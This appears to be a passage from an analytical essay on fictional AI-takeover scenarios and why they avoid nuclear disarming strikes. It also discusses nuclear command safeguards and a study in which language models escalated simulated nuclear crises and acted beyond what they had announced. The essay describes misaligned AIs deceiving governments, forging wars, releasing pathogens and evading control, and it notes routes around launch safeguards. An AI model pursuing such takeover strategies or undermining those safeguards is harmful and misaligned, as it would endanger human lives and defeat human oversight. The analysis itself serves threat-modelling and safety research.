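The AIs in Yudkowsky's email example and the Sable story act in secret, but that is little evidence about whether the stories assume that deterrence works, because those AIs would have to hide even if nobody had nuclear weapons. Shulman has doubts about both claims.

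AI 2027 gives deterrence the most credit, because nuclear weapons are among Agent-5's reasons for putting off a coup. Mueller's chapter distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with more harm than the attack is worth. Agent-5 is deterred by denial, because it worries that a coup would fail. Nothing in the story suggests that it would fear retaliation after winning, so the weapons restrain it only while they could still stop it.

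Veld's AIs are harder to restrain by punishment because they are willing to risk annihilation. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A small state can win if it cares more about the outcome than its stronger opponent does. An AI that will accept a nine-in-ten chance of destruction can outbid almost any government. In the AI Futures Project scenario, nuclear deterrence works on people and benefits the AIs. The United States responds to nuclear threats from Russia and China, and those threats help bring about the deal the AIs want.

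Clymer accepts that the weapons would survive but gives almost no weight to the threat of using them, which never comes close to making U3 call off the attack. U3 avoids the submarines because they are hard to destroy, not because Clymer trusts deterrence.

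## Whether the choice is made for the sake of the story

Clymer's plot could have gone straight from the laboratory to the plague, but he included the submarines and the forged war. This counts against the second explanation for the missing disarming strike, that authors prefer other routes because they are easier to write. However, Clymer and several other authors say they found a superhuman AI hard to write about, and some admit to simplifying.

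### What the writers say about the difficulty

Shortly before U3 starts work on its weapon, Clymer interrupts the story to complain about writing it. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and was reading about bioweapons and political plotting to invent a plan for a superintelligence. He kept typing and deleting. He expected any reader with some expertise to see that a young programmer had made the plan up. He also didn't much want to continue, because he thought an AI with U3's speed and share of the world's AI chips would obviously win.

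He could have stopped there and left the method to the reader's imagination. He calls that approach a "superintelligence of the gaps" and compares it to Greek plays in which a god arrives to resolve the plot. He finished the story partly because part of him would not believe in a takeover until he could picture one. He warns that his guesses are "probably wildly off", and he reminds readers who think governments would act differently that a Sunday afternoon blogger wrote U3's plan.

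U3's pathogens are therefore not Clymer's considered view of what a real AI would use. But he didn't choose biology to save himself work. He knew little about it and still gave it a whole chapter, with front companies, staff who think they are looking for an Alzheimer's cure, and months of experiments. As a programmer, he would have found it easier to have U3 win by hacking. The story's reason for a self-replicating weapon is also practical rather than literary: U3 can build it in secret.

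Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar admission in AI 2027 when the story reaches October 2027. From then on they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best people in most fields, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. They kept writing specific events because the project would have lost much of its value if they had only claimed that a clever enough system would find some way to win. Concrete predictions also let people check years later who was right.

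AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. Its authors say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. In the exercises, they had to be much more specific than people usually are when discussing AI takeover. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and his co-authors joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

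Someone writing a takeover story has to pick one method, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to many. Suppose six authors all think there is a 30 percent chance that an AI would attack with a pathogen, 20 percent that it would provoke a war, 10 percent that it would disarm the nuclear states, and 40 percent that it would do something nobody has thought of. If each writes about the most likely method they can describe, all six stories will include a plague, even though every author thinks one probably won't happen. AI 2027 chose its date in much the same way, since 2027 was its team's single most likely year and not their median. Takeover stories may therefore resemble each other more than their authors' beliefs do.

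AI 2027 also avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. In a note on persuasion, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they are not sure it could, and that such claims "naturally engender skepticism", so Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying instead. They may have kept a simultaneous attack on every missile submarine out of the main plot for the same reason, since it would invite the same doubts, but they don't say so. They did not leave out everything readers might doubt, since their scenario also has poisonous drones the size of insects.

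### What a pathogen does for a plot

A story about a pathogen needs only an AI, a laboratory and some unsuspecting staff, so the author doesn't have to follow nine nuclear-armed governments. The author can also give the disease whatever properties the plot requires. Sable's virus causes cancer a month after a mild cold, and the infections in AI 2027 do nothing until a chemical spray triggers them. Readers can't check an invented disease against real figures, and they don't expect the recipe, which a responsible author would withhold anyway. The release also gives the plot a single decisive moment.

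A disarming strike is much more work to write. The six states with missile submarines had 44 of them in 2026, and the ending may not work if the author forgets one. He also has to account for the silos, mobile launchers and bombers. He has to guess at the submarines' patrol routes, which are secret, but analysts publish estimates of the weapons themselves, so readers can catch his mistakes.

These difficulties matter only to an author who wants to show how the strike succeeds. A vaguer author could write that the AI had tracked every submarine for months and then sank them all in one night. AI 2027 gives about as much explanation for its pathogens. Convenience is therefore a good explanation for why nobody has written a detailed disarming strike, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few stories include even a brief strike in the main plot.

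### Two films that use nuclear weapons

Some stories do put AI and nuclear weapons together. *Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 short film by the Future of Life Institute, is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both built AI into their nuclear command systems. The American system, TLDR, analyses incoming data and recommends what to do.

A timeline that the Future of Life Institute published with the film follows both sides almost minute by minute. A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays over Taiwan, which shoots it down. China responds by testing an AI hacking program, which gets further than anyone intended, into the American nuclear command network through a fax machine in Nebraska. TLDR raises the alert level. The Chinese system detects this and begins protecting China's missiles, which TLDR reports as a further threat.

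China also has small underwater drones that secretly follow American missile submarines. One moves too close to the USS Nebraska, whose crew fires a decoy torpedo at it. The drone blows itself up to avoid capture, which sinks the submarine. The United States retaliates with a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan then launches 34 conventional cruise missiles at China, which fears that they are nuclear and fires its remaining 376 land-based warheads. The war starts about an hour and a half after the first drone went off course. The United States launches 699 warheads in reply. In all, 1,023 warheads reach their targets in the two countries, and nearly 8 billion people are left to starve.

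The drones and the cyberattack are both parts of a disarming strike, and the drones resemble those in AI 2027's footnote. The cyberattack still leaves China with about two thirds of its land-based warheads. The film-makers can use this failure because their plot is an accident, in which every failure makes things worse. An author whose AI has to win would need each part of the strike to succeed.

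The timeline also shows how much work a nuclear plot takes. It runs to about ten pages, cites real research, and covers only two of the nine nuclear states. Readers can check its details, which they can't do with an invented virus. For instance, it puts 162 warheads on the Nebraska, while Kristensen and Korda's estimates imply 80 to 100 on an American submarine in 2026.

*Artificial Escalation* is not a takeover story, though, because its AI system, TLDR, does not seek power. TLDR receives data unlike anything in its training, and its designers set it to overreact because they assumed a person could always overrule it.

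The AI in the 2025 Hollywood film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* is a real enemy. The Entity takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one after another, with help from members of a doomsday cult. It intends to fire them all and wants access to a digital bunker in South Africa where it can survive the war. The Entity therefore uses two of the six ways to deal with an arsenal, seizing and absorbing. Just before the launch, the heroes defeat it by trapping it on a portable drive as it tries to reach the bunker.

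The screenwriters had therefore noticed that a nuclear war would endanger the AI that started it. But a bunker would preserve only the Entity's software, not the means to rebuild industry, which Shulman's hidden seeds contain. An action film can leave out this problem because the hero wins before the Entity has to survive the aftermath, whereas AI 2027 and Clymer's story both continue for years after the attack.

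### Whether purpose explains the difference

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told TIME in 2023 that *Artificial Escalation* was meant to show how AI could speed up a conflict until people had no time to assess it or calm it down. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an accompanying opinion article, *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023), the day before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The article called for hard limits on AI in nuclear command, and a film with that message has to include nuclear weapons.

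Tegmark's general view of AI would not have led him to this plot. He told TIME in the same interview that his biggest concern was human extinction in the coming decades, and he mentioned the race to build superhuman AI. AI in Context wanted its film of the Sable story to convey the arguments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it kept the story's disease. Both groups worry about superhuman AI and both made short films, so they probably chose different weapons because they wanted viewers to learn different things.

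Safety writers may also want to avoid comparison with *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film in which a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war. A reader who is reminded of Skynet may decide that the whole danger is fiction. This is an inference, because none of the writers gives it as a reason for leaving the arsenals out. Clymer mentions Cameron only to describe a frightened public that starts to wonder whether it is living in one of his films. In AI 2027, people underestimate AI partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction, which suggests that its writers knew readers might underestimate the danger for the same reason.

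The makers of the nuclear film come closest to a direct statement. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they write that most depictions of people losing control of AI involve either a rogue system or malicious use. They call a third possibility the most realistic, in which people willingly hand over control while believing they still have it. Josh Keating, a foreign-policy journalist at Vox, made a related complaint in a podcast reported by Popverse, saying that films tend to focus on the fear of a superintelligent AI taking over the nuclear weapons, which for now is only theoretical. Both objections are to the rogue machine, so neither would stop a safety writer from using nuclear weapons in some other way, as Clymer does.

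Christopher McQuarrie, who directed *The Final Reckoning* and the film before it, explained his choice of villain in an interview quoted in SlashFilm's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission*. The *Mission: Impossible* series had already used nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and he wanted something fresh. He had also noticed that people were anxious about technology, and he wanted to give them "a release", as *Top Gun* had done for Cold War fears. His co-writer, Erik Jendresen, said in Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7* that he drew on horror films and their fear of the unknown.

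But an unseen program is hard to show on screen. According to Gizmodo, McQuarrie recalled telling Tom Cruise that a few years earlier the idea would have been "too intellectual for most people". In TheWrap's *After 'Dead Reckoning' Criticism*, he says an early cut of *The Final Reckoning* failed because the characters discussed the Entity before viewers knew what it was, so he added an opening that explains it. A threat to launch the world's missiles needs no such explanation, and a countdown gives the hero something to stop. The sequel probably went back to nuclear weapons for these reasons, but McQuarrie does not say so in these interviews. In *From dread to déjà vu*, the critic Luke Buckmaster complains that the sequel traded the first film's unease about AI and truth for stunts.

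If this is right, the films are little evidence of how an AI would treat nuclear arsenals. They do show that writers can use nuclear weapons when it suits their purpose, even if that means skipping most of the technical problems.

### Evidence against convenience

Clymer's submarines are still the best evidence that convenience is not the whole explanation. Few readers would have complained if he had left them out, and including them meant writing a whole chapter on a subject in which he claimed no more expertise than in biology. AI 2027's footnotes on nuclear weapons and undersea drones are similar evidence on a smaller scale, because its story would have made sense without them.

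The pattern also appears in nonfiction, where there is no plot to simplify. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* summarised the dangers that experts describe, listing biological and chemical weapons, a huge cyberattack on infrastructure and the centralisation of power, but no attempt to seize or destroy nuclear arsenals. It mentions nuclear war only when it quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. This is weak evidence, since a short news article also has to simplify, and its experts may have read the same stories or helped to inspire them.

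None of the authors describes drafting a disarming strike and discarding it because it was too hard to write, though the AI 2027 team explored many other branches and doesn't list them all. Kokotajlo, Veld, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit to simplifications, but these involve other choices: a single plague instead of a messier war, a treaty instead of a world war, and a near-future setting.

Convenience may still explain why Clymer drops the submarines once the forged war has failed, since dealing with them would have taken another chapter.

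## What the stories leave out about nuclear forces

Clymer may have dropped his submarines to avoid writing another chapter, or he may never have worked out what their crews would do. The second possibility would support the remaining explanation for the missing disarming strike, that authors have not modelled nuclear forces. An author who had modelled them could answer the questions in this table.

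| Question | Where the six stories deal with it |
|---|---|
| Would the weapons survive the AI's attack? | Shulman, Clymer and AI 2027 discuss submarines |
| What would a submarine crew do after losing contact with home? | None |
| Could anyone order a launch after the leaders had died? | None |
| Could a false alarm start a nuclear war? | None, although Clymer's U3 forges an order for a conventional strike |
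| What stops an AI from launching the weapons itself? | Veld's AIs cannot break into nuclear command, but he doesn't explain why |
| Would people use nuclear weapons against the AI? | Clymer's governments fire at Russia, and AI 2027 mentions the danger in a footnote |

Four of the six stories therefore show some thought about the weapons. None of them examines how people would come to fire them.

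### Crews that lose contact with home

A missile submarine's crew listens for very low frequency radio, which penetrates a little way into seawater and carries only short messages. The crew seldom replies, because a transmission could reveal the boat's position. If the messages stop, the captain has to work out whether the boat's equipment has failed or the country has been destroyed.

If a missile submarine loses contact for good, its captain's options depend on his navy. Since the late 1990s, an American captain has needed a combination that arrives with the launch order and that nobody on board knows. Without it, he cannot fire his 80 to 100 warheads unless his crew can defeat the lock. A British crew can launch without a code from London, but several people on board have to cooperate.

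British submarine commanders also carry orders for this situation. Each new prime minister handwrites a "letter of last resort" to each of the four submarine commanders, and the crew keeps it in a safe. The commander opens it if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British state and killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. The prime minister can reportedly tell him to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgment or join an allied navy. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

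An AI could not cancel these orders by killing or deceiving the government, and it could not hack in to read them because they exist only on paper. But prime ministers write them with a nuclear attack by another country in mind. If a disease wiped out the country, a commander might open the safe and find an order to retaliate, without knowing against whom. He might hold fire, or he might guess and fire at Russia. An AI like Consensus-1, which wants the world's industry intact, would have to deal with that submarine before the plague became obvious.

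### Perimeter and launch on warning

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could give an order. It entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed. Former Soviet officers have described how it works. The leadership switches it on during a crisis. The system then checks its sensors for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions, and checks whether the military's General Staff is still communicating. If it detects explosions and the General Staff has gone silent, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can then fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to Russia's other missiles. Some accounts describe the system as fully automatic, but the more detailed ones include the officers.

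A pathogen causes no explosions, so Perimeter should not activate during the plagues in AI 2027 and the Sable story. It matters much more in Clymer's story, where American and Chinese nuclear missiles hit Russian cities. If Perimeter was on and the General Staff had stopped communicating, the duty officers could have fired Russia's remaining missiles at the United States, even though their president had surrendered to U3. U3 might have switched the system off, or the officers might already have died. Clymer mentions none of this, which is some of the best evidence that he had not modelled Russia's nuclear forces.

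Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. Russia and the United States both keep this option. An AI could exploit it to start a nuclear war without launch codes by making an attack appear on the defender's screens.

Two false alarms suggest how hard it would be for an AI to provoke a nuclear launch by faking an attack. In 1979 someone loaded training data into an American warning computer. It showed a huge Soviet attack, but officers checked with the radar stations, which had seen nothing. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An AI would therefore have to deceive satellites and radars at the same time, show enough missiles to be believable, and act when leaders already expected war.

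Faking a missile attack is difficult, but U3 spends months forging a believable reason for war between the United States and China and never tries it. Clymer may have considered the idea and rejected it, but he gives no sign of it. Kimball wants the nuclear states to give up postures that call for a prompt nuclear counterattack. This would also make faked attacks less useful to an AI, since leaders who can wait will find out whether the missiles are real.

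### Why an AI would struggle to seize the weapons

To launch American land-based missiles, an AI would need the help of people who think they are obeying the president. The crews check the codes in an order against codes on sealed cards kept in a safe. Two officers in an underground control centre must then turn their keys together, and officers in a second centre normally must do the same. The missiles also need an unlocking code. An AI that had copied every file on the Pentagon's office network would still lack the codes and the crews' help. It might do better to attack the agency that generates the codes, because they must exist on a machine before anyone prints them.

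These barriers could explain the odd limit in AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, where the AIs gain access to drones and cruise missiles but not to nuclear command. Whoever controls a drone swarm's software largely controls the swarm, because it depends on software, networks and frequent updates, while a missile crew relies on paper, keys and training. Veld doesn't give this explanation, but the limit he chose is realistic.

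The barriers may weaken if governments rebuild their command systems around AI. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that this is unlikely to happen much. It describes a nuclear command system that is three generations old, and argues that an AI would have to be extremely hard for an enemy to mislead before anyone trusted it there. Developers have struggled to achieve that, and there has been no nuclear war to supply training data. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is good evidence about ordinary procurement, but the military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

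Kimball is more worried because the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are adding AI to their command systems to process information faster. He fears that commanders under pressure will receive lists of options generated by an algorithm. He suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block any AI action leading towards nuclear escalation.

The easiest way to get past the safeguards on nuclear weapons is to deceive the president, because every safeguard would then help carry out his order. Capturing or provoking a government is therefore a more believable plan than seizing its weapons, and a story about trusted AI advisers can leave out the launch procedure and stay plausible.

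### Nuclear weapons as a defence against an AI

People could also use nuclear weapons to stop a takeover. Michael Vermeer, who worked on RAND's study of extinction, examined one way of doing this in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He asks what the United States could do at short notice and without other countries' help if a hostile AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government.

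One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and antennas. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. That could permanently damage the small electronic components connected to it.

Vermeer estimates that one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would receive more than three quarters of it. At that strength, it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

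The United States has enough warheads for this. Two of its submarines carry at least 160 in total, and by Vermeer's figures, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500, fewer than the United States had deployed in 2026. But existing warheads and missiles may not suit the task. The explosions would also have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

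It is much less certain that the pulse would do enough damage. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so the 500 volts in Vermeer's example would fall to 50. He thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. He also points out that nobody can find out how much a pulse would damage real equipment without setting one off.

The AI might lose its electricity instead, since power lines are more exposed than chips, but everybody else would lose power too. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* warns that the pulse could shut down power plants, mobile phone towers and electronic devices, and that explosions higher up could destroy satellites. Vermeer argues that the attack makes sense only if it harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover first.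 The attack would also look to other nuclear states exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might fire at the United States.

He concludes that the method may not be viable. If a government knows where the AI is running, he would prefer that it cut the power to that group of data centres or to that region. He also considers shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the hostile one. He considers the programs relatively more promising, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too. Because he finds no reliable remedy, he puts most weight on preventing such a crisis.

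No government in the six stories tries a high-altitude nuclear explosion, although it would suit Clymer's plot unusually well. U3's camps keep AI hardware and manufacturing machines under canopies, which would shield them from the electromagnetic pulse far less than a metal building would. The attackers would not need to tell real camps from decoys, because the pulse would cover both. By then most people are dead and the power grid is failing, so another blackout would do little further harm. The pulse might not damage equipment that U3 had switched off and packed in metal containers, and 150 explosions might not reach every camp, since the camps are on every major continent. Even so, a president with hundreds of unused submarine warheads would have had a reason to try.

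### A slow pandemic traced to an AI

Suppose a disease like Sable's has been spreading for two months when investigators discover that an AI designed it. The AI runs on 1.2 million chips in six large data centres, three in the United States, one in Britain and two in China. It also has 2,000 chips in a place nobody has found. Eight American missile submarines are at sea, and most leaders are still alive. These figures are invented, except for the number of submarines, which is at the low end of the usual range.

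The American president, or his successor if he had died, could order a launch alone. The British prime minister could order the one British submarine on patrol to launch. The crews could not properly act on their own. A British commander would have no reason to open his letter while London was still sending messages, and Perimeter would have detected no explosions.

The submarines could destroy any of the six data centres, which are large buildings at known locations. The navy would send new coordinates, and each site would need only one warhead. The crews could not target the 2,000 hidden chips because they would have no way of finding them from the sea.

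The president would not need to use the submarines against the three American sites, because he could have their power cut, as Vermeer recommends. Britain could do the same. That would leave the AI with the 400,000 chips in China and its small hidden cluster. If Chinese leaders accepted the evidence, they could switch off their sites too.

China might not accept the evidence, because it would come from a rival and the AI might be treating millions of Chinese patients or advising the leadership. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a RAND exercise in which players acting as senior US officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack correctly was a key need, because other countries' responses depended on it. In the pandemic example, American officials might help most by letting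 Chinese scientists examine the servers.

If China still refused, the president could threaten to strike the two sites. The strike would take only two warheads, but Chinese officers who saw a missile rising from the Pacific could not know how many it carried or where they were aimed. The president would risk nuclear war to destroy a third of the AI's chips.

Losing all six sites would leave the AI with less than 0.2 percent of its computing power. This would probably stop the takeover, at least until the hidden copy rebuilt its strength, but it would also stop the treatment. If each patient needs one chip for an hour, as in the calculation for Sable, 1.2 million chips could treat 28.8 million people a day. To continue the treatment, governments would have to run some of the chips under a different AI, which they could do after switching off the power but not after a nuclear strike.

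Nuclear weapons would therefore matter mainly as a threat against the last two sites, and only during the first months. Two years later, the AI might have robots and data centres in thirty countries. The same eight submarines could then fire at least 640 warheads and still leave the AI enough to rebuild.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The pandemic example assumes that people decide whether to fire. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead gave that decision to three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. They played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.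 The two sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war, in 95 percent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

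The rules partly explain these results, because the side that escalates further gains territory and a large enough lead wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but a model playing to win still has a good reason to use nuclear weapons. Human players also used them in some of Cancian's games about Taiwan, though his rules were too different for a direct comparison. Payne cites a closer comparison from 2024, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

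Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won against another model. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. Veld's AIs similarly consider a desperate attack because a rival is about to overtake them. GPT-5.2's results are a reason to doubt that a system that is cautious when it has plenty of time would stay cautious when it was about to lose.

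The games are much weaker evidence of whether an AI would try to take over. Payne gave each model a country, an arsenal and an enemy, whereas a misaligned AI would start with none of these and have data centres to protect. The models were also playing characters. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and willing to take risks, so some of the aggression may be role-play. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

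The study is more relevant to stories in which leaders rely on AI advice. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases at higher levels of escalation. An AI trying to capture a government would need to build trust and exploit it in much the same way. But an adviser that treats tactical nuclear strikes as a normal option could also cause a war that no AI wanted. AI Frontiers argues in response to Payne's study that no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice on whether to use nuclear weapons. AI 2027 assumes that leaders would come to trust Agent-5 after months of daily conversations, and Payne's games cannot show which view is right.

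### When the omission matters

An author could reply that these omissions are harmless. If an AI has copies and factories in enough hidden places, no crew, letter or automatic system can destroy it, and a realistic account of nuclear command would only make the story longer. Vermeer's paper supports this reply for an AI that has spread around the world and no longer needs people to maintain it. The reply holds for Shulman's AI once it has its seeds, and for Consensus-1 in 2030.

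Nuclear weapons can threaten an AI while it depends on a few large sites. Agent-5 depends on such sites in December 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say so when they give nuclear weapons as a reason for its caution. Sable depends on them for most of its story. Escaped copies reduce this vulnerability only slightly, because a copy without a large cluster cannot do the work that a takeover needs.

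Even then, a government can usually cut the power or send the police. It would need nuclear weapons only if ordinary methods could not reach the sites. That might happen if the sites were in another nuclear state, as in the pandemic example and in Veld's scenario, where the AIs shelter in several nuclear states.

The government might also have lost its other forces, as it does in Shulman's account when its automated army stops obeying. The submarine and missile crews might then be the only powerful forces still taking orders from people. Shulman does not say whether a president in that position would fire at the AI's data centres.
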